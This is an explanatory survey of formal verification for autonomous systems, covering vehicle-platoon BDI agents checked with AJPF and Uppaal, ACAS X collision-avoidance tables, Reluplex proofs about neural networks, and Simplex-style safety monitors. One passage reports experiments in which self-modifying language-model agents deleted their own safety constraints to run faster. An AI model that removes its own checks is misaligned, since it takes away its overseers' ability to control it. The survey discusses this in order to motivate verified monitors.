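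They recommend writing down important assumptions, testing them on the real hardware, and adding runtime monitors that raise an alarm when an assumption stops being true. The Remote Agent's second run had the kind of problem such a monitor could catch. As the ion engine was starting, a message about the spacecraft's state got lost on its way to the Remote Agent, which left the Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. This did no harm. The team had known that the Remote Agent depended on every message arriving and that resending the values at regular intervals would remove the weakness, but had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

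## Proving properties of the agents in a vehicle platoon

The Ames group checked a hand-made model of the Deep Space 1 executive, not the program itself. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Sheffield built agents for a vehicle platoon in a programming language designed for model checking, and checked the same code that controls the vehicles.

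A platoon is a line of vehicles on a motorway. A professional driver controls the first vehicle, and the others follow it automatically with short gaps, which saves fuel and road space. An agent in each following vehicle requests permission to join or leave, and switches automatic control on and off. The agents ran in a driving simulator and on outdoor rovers.

### The reasoning cycle of a BDI agent

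The platoon agents are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. An agent's beliefs are the statements it has stored about itself or its surroundings, along with any that follow from these by its rules, and they may be false. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, usually with a plan for each.

The team wrote the agents in Gwendolen, a language that Dennis and Farwer developed alongside tools for checking agent programs (*Gwendolen*). Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) describe the language's reasoning cycle in the longer journal version of the platoon study. The agent reads its sensors and messages and stores the results as beliefs. New beliefs create intentions, which wait in a queue. The agent takes the intention at the front and, if that intention has no plan yet, uses the first plan in the program that fits the event and the agent's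 current beliefs. It carries out one step of the plan, moves the intention to the back of the queue and reads its sensors again.

### Separating decisions from control

Conventional feedback controllers, not the agent, steer and brake the vehicle, continuously correcting its speed and position. A separate program translates between the agent and the controllers. If the vehicle ahead is 19.4 metres away and the threshold is 20 metres, the program gives the agent the belief that it is close enough. The program also translates the agent's commands, such as "automatic steering on", into instructions for the controllers.

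Separating the agent's decisions from the vehicle's continuous motion makes the decisions checkable. A distance can take infinitely many values, but the agent either holds the belief "close enough" or doesn't. The platoon agent has 28 beliefs, 12 goals, and 14 actions and messages, so a computer can explore everything it might do. The traditional alternative, a hybrid automaton, combines decisions and continuous motion in one model. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, point out that a model checker then has to calculate which speeds and positions are possible in each state. These depend on earlier states, so the checker usually has to deal with the whole system at once.

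### Joining a platoon

A vehicle that wants to join in front of another vehicle, X, goes through these steps:

1. It sends a request to the leader.
2. If the platoon has room for another member, the leader tells X to drop back. When X has opened a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends the joining vehicle an agreement.
3. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane.
4. The agent switches on automatic speed control, and the vehicle closes up on the one ahead.
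5. At less than 20 metres, the agent switches on automatic steering and informs the leader.
6. The leader tells X to reduce its gap to about 5 metres, and then confirms that the vehicle has joined.

Kamali and colleagues set three safety requirements for joining. A vehicle must not change lane until the leader has agreed. It must be in the correct lane and approach the vehicle ahead before autonomous control begins. Automatic steering must stay off until the vehicle is close enough. Read literally, the second requirement contradicts step 4, where the vehicle approaches under automatic speed control. The formula the team checked avoids the contradiction by requiring only that the agent believe it has changed lane before it switches on automatic speed control.

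Except in an emergency, a vehicle is also required to get the leader's permission before leaving and to keep autonomous control on until it has opened the maximum gap. The leader handles only one request at a time, because vehicles could crash if one left while another was joining next to it.

### One Gwendolen plan

The joining procedure takes up six plans in the agent's program. This one starts the lane change:

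| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `+!joining(X, Y) [achieve]` | Trigger: the agent has the goal that vehicle X should join in front of vehicle Y |
| `B name(X)` | Condition: it believes that it is vehicle X |
| `B join_agreement(X, Y)` | Condition: it believes that the leader has agreed |
| `~B changed_lane` | Condition: it does not believe that it has changed lane |
| `~G set_spacing(Z)` | Condition: it has no goal of adjusting its gap |
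| `+!speed_contr(0)`, `+!steering_contr(0)` | Step: switch speed and steering to manual |
| `perf(changing_lane(1))` | Step: start the lane change |
| `*changed_lane` | Step: wait until it believes that it has changed lane |

The word "achieve" means the goal remains until the agent believes it has joined. So when this plan ends, the agent looks for another plan with the same trigger and finds the one that switches on automatic speed control. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the conditions of an earlier plan become true again, and the agent returns control to the driver and sends a new request.

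### A requirement about beliefs and actions

The rule against changing lane without an agreement becomes this formula:

G (goal(join) → (¬do(change_lane) W believe(agreement)))

G again stands for "always", ¬ for "not" and W for "unless". The formula means that whenever the agent has the goal of joining, it does not start to change lane unless it believes it has the leader's agreement.

Kamali and colleagues give most of the other requirements in a simpler form, such as "if the agent never believes it has the agreement, it never switches on automatic speed control." This form is trivially true of a run in which the agent acts too early and the agreement arrives afterwards. A model checker would still catch the error, as long as its description of the surroundings allowed for runs in which no agreement comes. The agent cannot know whether an agreement will arrive later, so if it ever acted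 too early, it would do the same in one of those runs and violate the requirement.

### How AJPF checks the program itself

The model checker is called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). Gwendolen programs run in an interpreter written in Java, which runs on a later version of the Ames group's Java PathFinder that executes Java programs directly. Like SPIN, AJPF tries every way a run could continue, for instance with and without a message arriving. It checks whether an agent believes something by looking in the interpreter's own store of beliefs.

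AJPF can check the agent's program without simplifying it, but requires a description of the inputs the agent might receive. Dennis and colleagues recommend trying every possible combination of inputs, so that the result doesn't depend on how the outside world behaves. This was infeasible for the platoon agent, so Kamali and colleagues wrote two small automata that produce realistic messages and vehicle responses. They acknowledge that the proofs do not cover completely unanticipated inputs.

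AJPF is also slow. The 2016 version of the study reports that checking the agent took about 12 hours. The 2017 version reports about 20 minutes, although its conclusion still mentions 12 hours for some properties. The agent has only 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions, but the Java interpreter takes many steps to run each of the agent's steps. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) cites a comparison in which checking the same property took 65 seconds in SPIN and 9 hours in AJPF, about 500 times as long.

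### Uppaal and the timing of the whole platoon

AJPF could not check several agents together because their beliefs and messages combine in too many ways. It also could not represent time. The team therefore used a second model checker, Uppaal, for the platoon as a whole. Uppaal works with timed automata, which have clocks as well as states, so a step can have a condition such as "between 15 and 25 seconds after the command".

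The agent's part of the Uppaal model came from the 1,396 states that AJPF had found. An algorithm removed everything internal to the agent, leaving only its inputs, commands and messages. It then deleted the 650 states that had become empty and merged equivalent ones, leaving 174. Further rounds reduced these to 34. The researchers turned these into 29 Uppaal states by hand and added time limits.

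Uppaal took less than 3 seconds to verify the properties for a leader and three following vehicles. A joining vehicle gets an agreement only after another vehicle has made room for it, and the gap closes afterwards. Joining takes 50 to 90 seconds, and leaving takes 30 to 50 seconds.

These times do not match the figures given for the individual steps, which are 20 ± 5 seconds for a lane change and 10 ± 5 seconds for adjusting a gap or closing up. Joining consists of one lane change and three of the shorter steps, so it should take 30 to 70 seconds. Leaving should take 20 to 40 seconds. The published limits would be right if each step took between its nominal time and 10 seconds longer, so the written description and the Uppaal model probably differ.

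### Joining the two results

Let A be an agent, V its vehicle and C the communications between vehicles. V′ and C′ are versions of V and C without time limits, and A′ is the agent reduced to its inputs and outputs. The symbol ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "has the property". For two vehicles, the argument is that if

V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φ_belief (checked with AJPF)

V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φ_belief (checked with AJPF)

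V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φ_time (checked with Uppaal)

then the complete system V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂ has both properties.

Removing time limits only adds possible behaviours. For example, a message that had to arrive within three seconds may now arrive at any time. If the agent obeys a rule in all these cases, it also obeys the rule in the subset that the time limits allow. Replacing A with A′ does not affect the timing, because both have the same inputs and outputs and the agent's computation takes almost no time.

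The argument works only if each property about beliefs concerns a single agent and no property mixes beliefs with deadlines, as in "within five seconds, the agent believes that it has joined". It also assumes that A′ matches the agent exactly. The reduction from 34 states to 29 was done by hand, so the model could still differ from the program.

### The missing plans for a failed lane change

V′ must include everything that the real vehicle can do, but the first version left out failed lane changes. Whenever the agent asked for a lane change in the model, it received confirmation that the vehicle had changed lane, whereas a real driver may fail to find space. The agent had no plans for this situation, and AJPF could not detect the omission because the situation never arose in the model. The researchers discovered the problem, the only error in the agent that they describe, in the driving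 simulator, then corrected the model and the agent.

*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) addresses this weakness by using the same description of the surroundings twice. AJPF uses it before the system runs, and a runtime monitor then compares it with what happens. The monitor would have raised an alarm at the first failed lane change, but it could not have supplied the missing plans.

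### A safe choice and a safe outcome

Dennis and colleagues state openly that their method proves that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, not that nothing bad ever happens. This guarantees that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They consider this the right property to check when an agent replaces a human operator, because people can ask whether a competent operator would have made the same choice with the same information.

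The agent's beliefs may be false. If a faulty sensor reports that the vehicle ahead is 15 metres away when it is really 40, the agent believes that it is close enough and switches on automatic steering too early. Every formula that AJPF has proved still holds, but the proofs do not make the mistake less frequent. If the sensor fails this way in one join out of 10,000, the agent switches too early equally often.

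The team replies that perception and control need their own evidence. Control engineers have established ways to analyse whether a controller keeps its distance, and sensors can be tested separately. This division of labour is reasonable, and it also helps after an accident, because a record of the agent's beliefs shows whether it decided badly or had the wrong information. But the reply depends on the quality of that other evidence. Kamali and colleagues cite an engineering analysis of the controllers' stability and robustness, but they give no error rates for the sensors.

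The proofs also assume that messages always get through. The team had planned two procedures for delayed messages, one to keep the platoon safe during a short delay and the other to dissolve it after a long one. Adding these made the agent so large that AJPF could not verify any property, so the team left them out of the verified program. This is a serious omission, because a vehicle travelling at 90 km/h covers a 5-metre gap in a fifth of a second.

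### Adding space to the proofs

The original study assumed that lane changes were safe. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a controller that checks for free space. Each vehicle has a reservation, the stretch of road it occupies plus its stopping distance. To change lanes, a vehicle first claims a stretch of the next lane, much like switching on a turn signal. If the claim still overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation after a set time, the controller reports to the agent that the lane change has failed. Otherwise, the controller turns the claim into a reservation, and the vehicle holds space in both lanes while it moves across.

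The researchers used Uppaal to verify, for four vehicles and a leader, that the new controller causes no deadlock, that vehicles can still join and leave within the same time limits, and that no lane change starts while there is a potential collision. They did not run AJPF again, because the controller exchanges the same messages with the agent as before. But they describe the agent's program as unchanged in one passage and as slightly changed in another. If it changed at all, the earlier AJPF results do not strictly apply to it.

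They also reused an earlier proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that no two reservations ever overlap. This property is about positions on the road instead of beliefs, so it is much closer to a safe outcome. But the proof assumes that all vehicles keep their distance and follow the rules for claims when they change lane near the platoon. Human drivers in other cars make no claims, and one who cuts into a gap breaks this assumption.

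The definition of a reservation is also a problem, because a vehicle at 90 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop, even when braking hard, so the reservations of vehicles driving 5 metres apart would always overlap. The theorem fits a platoon only if the stopping distance means something shorter, such as the extra room a vehicle needs when the one ahead brakes at the same time.

### Learned components inside BDI agents

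The platoon agents do not learn, and the proofs apply to a fixed set of plans. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys attempts to add learning and sorts them by whether the learning affects an agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. How learning would affect the proofs depends largely on which of these it changes.

Proofs about an agent's decisions still hold if machine learning only supplies the agent's beliefs. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, recommend such a design, in which a BDI agent makes the main decisions and neural networks do narrower jobs such as classifying images. The agent still obeys its rules, but it may hold more false beliefs, so engineers need to know how often the network is wrong.

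*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) replaces the network with a small probabilistic model based on the network's test performance in each type of condition. This model can be used to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the whole system makes an error, even if conditions change along the way. The method was tested on an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses error margins that vary with the situation, since a network might judge distances well at 10 metres and badly at 60. A single margin would have to be wide enough for the worst situation. Both methods give statistical rather than absolute guarantees, and depend on test data that resemble real use.

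Proofs are harder to preserve if the agent can change its plans. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents Updating Action Descriptions and Plans*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, describes BDI agents that track how well their actions work, learn new descriptions of those actions and repair the affected plans while running. A platoon agent of this kind might learn that lane changes take longer on ice. But AJPF checked the old plans, and checking the new ones could take from 20 minutes to 12 hours. In the meantime, the vehicle would have to stay out of the platoon or use unverified plans.

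*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports on research from May 2026 that combined the BDI design with language models to produce agents that modify their own goals and rewrite their own code. In early experiments, agents deleted their safety constraints to run faster. A proof about the original program does not cover the code that replaces it, and the guide calls for constraints that the agent cannot modify. A separate monitor is one way to provide them. For a nuclear inspection robot, engineers wrote such a monitor in Gwendolen and checked it with AJPF.

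Many agents based on language models store what they know as ordinary text. AJPF can look up whether "agreement" is among an agent's beliefs, but a paragraph of text may imply an agreement without stating it. A person or program must translate the text into logic before AJPF can check it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that this translation introduces errors of meaning, so the verification may run on an inaccurate model.

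Model checking does not always require explicit beliefs. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that checks a language model's choices in small tasks, such as driving a taxi around a grid with limited fuel. The tool prompts the language model with a description of the current state and uses its answers to work out what can happen next. This is practical only when the number of states is manageable and each choice depends on the current state alone. The platoon agent's choices also depend on goals and plans it adopted earlier.

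Agiollo and Omicini criticise a tendency to treat beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary once a learned model can produce the behaviour directly. Without them, a rule such as "do not change lane unless you believe the leader has agreed" has nothing in the program to refer to. Quartey's *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) restores some of this structure for robots that are not BDI agents. Each learned skill predicts its effects, such as "the robot is holding the book", as well as the robot's movements. A planner can use the predictions to combine skills, follow their progress and replan after a failure. But the predictions are also learned, so they can be wrong like any other belief.

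## Aircraft collision avoidance: from a cost function to proofs about neural networks

Programmers wrote the platoon agent's decisions explicitly, so a reader can follow them plan by plan. In ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots or drones on how to avoid colliding with another aircraft, a computer derives the decisions. Engineers write a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a list of costs. The computer then finds the policy (a choice of action for every situation) with the lowest expected cost.

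The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009 as a successor to TCAS, the system all large airliners carry. TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft in a straight line and applies a large set of handwritten rules. The reasons for some of these rules have been lost, according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010). *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one TCAS revision took nearly six years although it contained only a few changes.

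The rules can also fail when pilots behave unexpectedly. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that TCAS could have prevented the accident by reversing its advice to the second crew, which was following it, but its rules did not allow this.

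### The Bellman equation

Engineers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities and costs. A state includes the relative height of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds and the previous advisory. A collision has a very high cost and an alert a low one. The best action in each state follows from the Bellman equation:

J(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

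J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′ one second later. The sum runs over all possible next states. The expected cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average cost of what may follow, and the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost.

The computer starts at the moment the aircraft pass each other and works backwards one second at a time, a technique called dynamic programming. For the 2012 version, which needed up to 10 million states, the computation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state every second and uses the table to find the action with the lowest cost. The estimate is a set of possible states with different weights, because the sensors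 are imprecise.

In an invented example, an intruder, the usual term for the other aircraft, is flying at level 0. The aircraft with the system is at level 1, and the two will pass in two seconds. If they are on the same level at that moment, they collide, at a cost of 100. The only advisory is "climb", which costs 5 for each second it lasts. It has an 80 percent chance of taking the aircraft up one level. Otherwise, the pilot has not reacted yet and the aircraft stays on its level. Without an advisory, the aircraft has an 80 percent chance of staying on its level, a 10 percent chance of drifting up one level and a 10 percent chance of drifting down one.

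One second before the aircraft pass, the expected costs are:

| Level | No advisory | Climb | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The computer can now work out the decision at level 1 one second earlier:

- No advisory: 0.1 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.5
- Climb: 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 6

Climbing is cheaper, so the table stores "climb" for this state.

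Suppose pilots complain about needless alerts, and the engineers raise the cost of an alert from 5 to 8. The lowest costs one second before passing become 28, 8 and 0. Giving no advisory now costs 9.2 and climbing costs 9.6, so the system waits a second and issues an alert only if the aircraft has not drifted upwards. This avoids the alert in one encounter out of ten, but the probability of a collision rises from zero to 2 percent. The engineers never wrote down that they would accept this trade-off.

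### Requirements in the form of costs

The developers of ACAS X have written goals, mainly to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, but they cannot put these goals directly into the table. Instead, they choose costs, compute a table, simulate it, and change the costs if the results are unsatisfactory. Holland and colleagues list costs for near collisions and for starting, strengthening and reversing an advisory, as well as a small reward for ending one.

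The team went through nine rounds of this in fifteen months. To measure safety, they simulated millions of encounters from a model based on nine months of American radar data. To measure nuisance, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had raised an alert. The tables from the first three rounds issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind, which tell the pilot to climb or descend. The team raised the general cost of alerts and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. In the ninth round, ACAS X issued 28 percent fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. It issued 50 percent fewer alerts in total according to the paper's results section, and 59 percent fewer according to its summary.

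The developers measure safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio was 3.60 percent for TCAS and 1.48 percent for ACAS X. More than half of the remaining risk with ACAS X came from near collisions that its advice caused.

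The table's behaviour depends on the model as much as on the costs. In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X issued 38 percent more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because the model did not include such approaches. A reviewer could not have predicted this increase from the list of costs. The developers now have a variant, ACAS Xo, for these approaches.

A table also complicates review. Changing one cost can alter its advice in millions of states, whereas a requirement such as the morphine pump's hourly limit traces to one hazard. Kochenderfer and colleagues anticipated in their 2010 report that engineers might be unable to understand the table directly. Certification would then depend partly on confidence in the method that produced it, as well as on simulations and flight tests.

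### Conditions for safe advice

Simulations cover only a finite number of encounters, and they can share mistaken assumptions with the model used to generate the table. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore worked out independently when each advisory is safe, then compared their results with the table.

For the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", they considered the slowest climb that still complies. The aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until it reaches 1,500 feet per minute, then climbs steadily. Every other permitted path lies above this one. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every future time t,

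|r − rₙ(t)| > 500 or h − hₙ(t) < −100

where r and h are the intruder's initial distance and relative height in feet, and rₙ(t) and hₙ(t) are how far the aircraft has moved towards the intruder and how far it has climbed. In other words, the intruder must always be either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below. If both aircraft start level at the same height and the pilot reacts at once, climbing 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is then safe as long as the aircraft will not come within 500 feet horizontally before that.

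Jeannin and colleagues proved that if every advisory meets its condition, a near mid-air collision never happens. They used differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Further proofs allow for a delay before the pilot reacts and for encounters at any angle. All of them assume that neither aircraft turns, that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant and that the pilot complies. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the guarantee. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2022), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later modelled encounters as games, a more natural way to represent an intruder that makes its own choices.

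The condition was too strict for ACAS X, which often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if needed. The mild advisory fails the condition if following it forever would be dangerous. Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a weaker condition, which they call "safeable", requiring that a later advisory can still prevent the near collision.

### 648 billion states

The examined version of the table stored scores for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. Checking them took 480 processor cores about eight days. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition but another advisory would have met it.

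About 15 billion of the 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force were counterexamples to the strict condition. The weaker condition, applied to the whole table, had between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on how quickly pilots react and how sharply they accelerate. The highest figure is 0.14 percent of the states in the table. This percentage is not an accident rate, because some states are much more common than others in real flight and an advisory that fails the condition is not always dangerous.

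In one of the strict counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two will pass in 20 seconds. With no advisory, the climbing aircraft would pass about 560 feet above the intruder, but the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft gains only about 70 more feet and the intruder passes roughly 30 feet above it, unless a later advisory corrects the mistake.

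The developers of ACAS X had already found this behaviour in simulations and were changing the system. Simulation can therefore find such problems, but only the comparison with the proved conditions covered every stored state. The comparison did not cover the states in between, for which ACAS X interpolates, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. For these reasons, Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

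### From a table to 45 neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns. Its table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

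Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. Between the inputs and outputs are six layers of 50 units each, which gives a network about 13,300 adjustable numbers. That is very few by the standards of modern AI, but still far too many for a person to follow.

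Unlike the table, a network has no list of entries to check. It gives an answer for every input, and a finite set of tests can miss a bad answer at an input between two that passed. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered these insufficient for this reason.

### Splitting cases at each unit

Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function is called a ReLU. Once the case for every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can determine whether any input breaks a given property. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

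Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", avoids most of them. It searches for an input that breaks the property. At first it lets some units' outputs differ from max(0, x), then it repairs these one at a time. It splits the problem into a unit's two cases only if it has to repair that unit repeatedly (five times in the experiments). Each split also narrows the range of values that other units can take, which often settles their cases too. Katz and colleagues frequently found that after splitting on about 10 percent of the units, they didn't need to split on the rest.

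A network with a single input x and two units is enough to demonstrate this. The units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Reluplex would look for an input in that range with y > 1:

1. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit must output zero. Then y = x, which is at most 1, a contradiction.
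2. If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0, so the second unit outputs −x. Then y = −x, which is also at most 1, another contradiction.

No such input exists, so the property holds. Two units have four combinations of cases, but a single split was enough.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

One of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never answers "clear of conflict". In symbols,

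(1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ |θ| ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ v_own ≥ 980 ∧ v_int ≥ 960) → score(clear) > min(other scores)

where ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and v_own and v_int are the speeds in feet per second. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied, in a total of less than eight hours.

It proved five other properties for every network they applied to. It proved another for 41 of 45 networks but ran out of time on the other four, and it reached no result on one further property. It also found an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

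The last property was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Correcting a mistaken requirement is reasonable, but a requirement that engineers relax after a failed check provides weaker evidence than one they set beforehand and keep.

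Verifying such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. On eight simple problems, the best general-purpose solver solved three within four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight in under two minutes each. However, Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but did not guarantee that these errors could never produce a false proof. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, a type widely used for images.

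### From one advisory to a whole encounter

In the head-on property above, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 22 feet. A network can therefore satisfy the property even when a near collision is already unavoidable. More generally, a property of a single output does not cover how the aircraft moves after the advisory or what the network advises next. A series of individually reasonable turns, first left and then right, can still end in a collision.

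Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, connect the two kinds of proof:

1. A proof about motion supplies a set of states and a list of permitted advisories for each. If an aircraft in the set follows a permitted advisory, it has no near collision and is still in the set when the next advisory is due.
2. A network checker searches the whole set for a state in which the network's advisory is not permitted.
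3. If there is no such state, an aircraft that starts in the set stays in it after every advisory, and therefore never has a near collision, however long the encounter lasts.

For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues took the set and the permitted advisories from Jeannin and colleagues. These conditions contain curves, such as the parabola of an accelerating climb, but most network checkers accept only straight-line constraints. They therefore approximated the curves with straight lines and then tested each apparent violation against the exact formula. They also grouped the cases so that the checker didn't search the same inputs repeatedly, which reduced the number of separate queries from as many as 39 trillion to about 19,000.

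They applied the method to research networks that advise climbs and descents, each with 270 units, rather than to the ACAS Xu networks. For intruders in level flight, they checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. For each of the other six, the checker found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one example, the network advises a climb and then a descent, which causes an avoidable near collision six seconds later. Engineers could use such regions to retrain a network or to decide when a fallback controller should take over.

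Even the two positive results are narrow. A less complete search found unsafe advice from the same two networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. The analysis also left out "clear of conflict", so it does not cover cases where a network fails to give a warning. The method can also be used outside aviation, and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies KeYmaera X to neural networks that control cars.

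### ACAS X in 2025 and 2026

By January 2026, regulators in the United States and Europe had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*. A year earlier, a regional jet and a military helicopter had collided over the Potomac River in Washington, which increased interest in the system. Proposed legislation would press the FAA to plan for its widespread adoption. In July 2026, US accident investigators were still urging Congress to reconcile competing House and Senate bills, Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*.

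In a simulation of the Potomac accident, a prototype of the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, would have warned the helicopter's crew of the other aircraft 73 seconds before the collision. The airliner version would have done no better than TCAS. Both versions would have alerted pilots to the traffic without telling them what to do, because designers suppress climb and descend advisories at low height. A better cost function or a more thorough proof would not have changed this unless the designers had also lowered the height limit.

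TCAS was still the last line of defence when two airliners nearly collided over Atlanta in the summer of 2026. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, an article that promotes an additional cockpit traffic display, cites a study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly to TCAS advisories. Under international standards, pilots are expected to respond within five seconds. If that study is representative, pilots often do not comply with advisories in the way that the proofs by Jeannin and colleagues and by Teuber and colleagues assume.

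## A nuclear inspection robot with a separately verified safety agent

Unlike ACAS X, which relies on pilots to follow its advice, a runtime monitor with authority over the controls can act by itself. Engineers can leave a capable but unverified controller unchanged and base the safety argument on a small, independent, verified component that overrides it when necessary. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies this idea to a robot that inspects nuclear sites. Its monitor is a BDI agent written in Gwendolen, like the agents in the vehicle platoon.

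### The Simplex architecture

A sorting program illustrates the principle. A complicated new program sorts lists quickly but may contain mistakes. A short checker examines each result, and if anything is missing or out of order, a slow, simple program that engineers have proved correct sorts the original list again. The final result is therefore always correct, even when the fast program makes mistakes.

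The Simplex architecture does the same for machines. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes early work on it at Carnegie Mellon University. A Simplex system has an unverified advanced controller, a simpler backup controller, and a decision module that chooses which controller is in charge. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to maintain or recover safety, so a delivery robot's backup might only brake.

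A robot can't undo a collision and try again, so the decision module must switch before anything goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, but no controller can now prevent it. If the brakes can slow the car by a metres per second every second, it can stop within d metres only if its speed v satisfies

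v² ≤ 2ad

States that meet this condition are recoverable, and the backup has to take over while the car is still in one of them. The module also needs a margin for movement between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to work out how far the system could move in one time step, shrink the set of recoverable states by that much, and switch to the backup as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

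A weak backup restricts the advanced controller because it must take over earlier, just as gentle brakes must be applied earlier than strong ones. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this restriction for mobile robots by switching between several backups according to the situation.

A monitor can guarantee safety only under these conditions:

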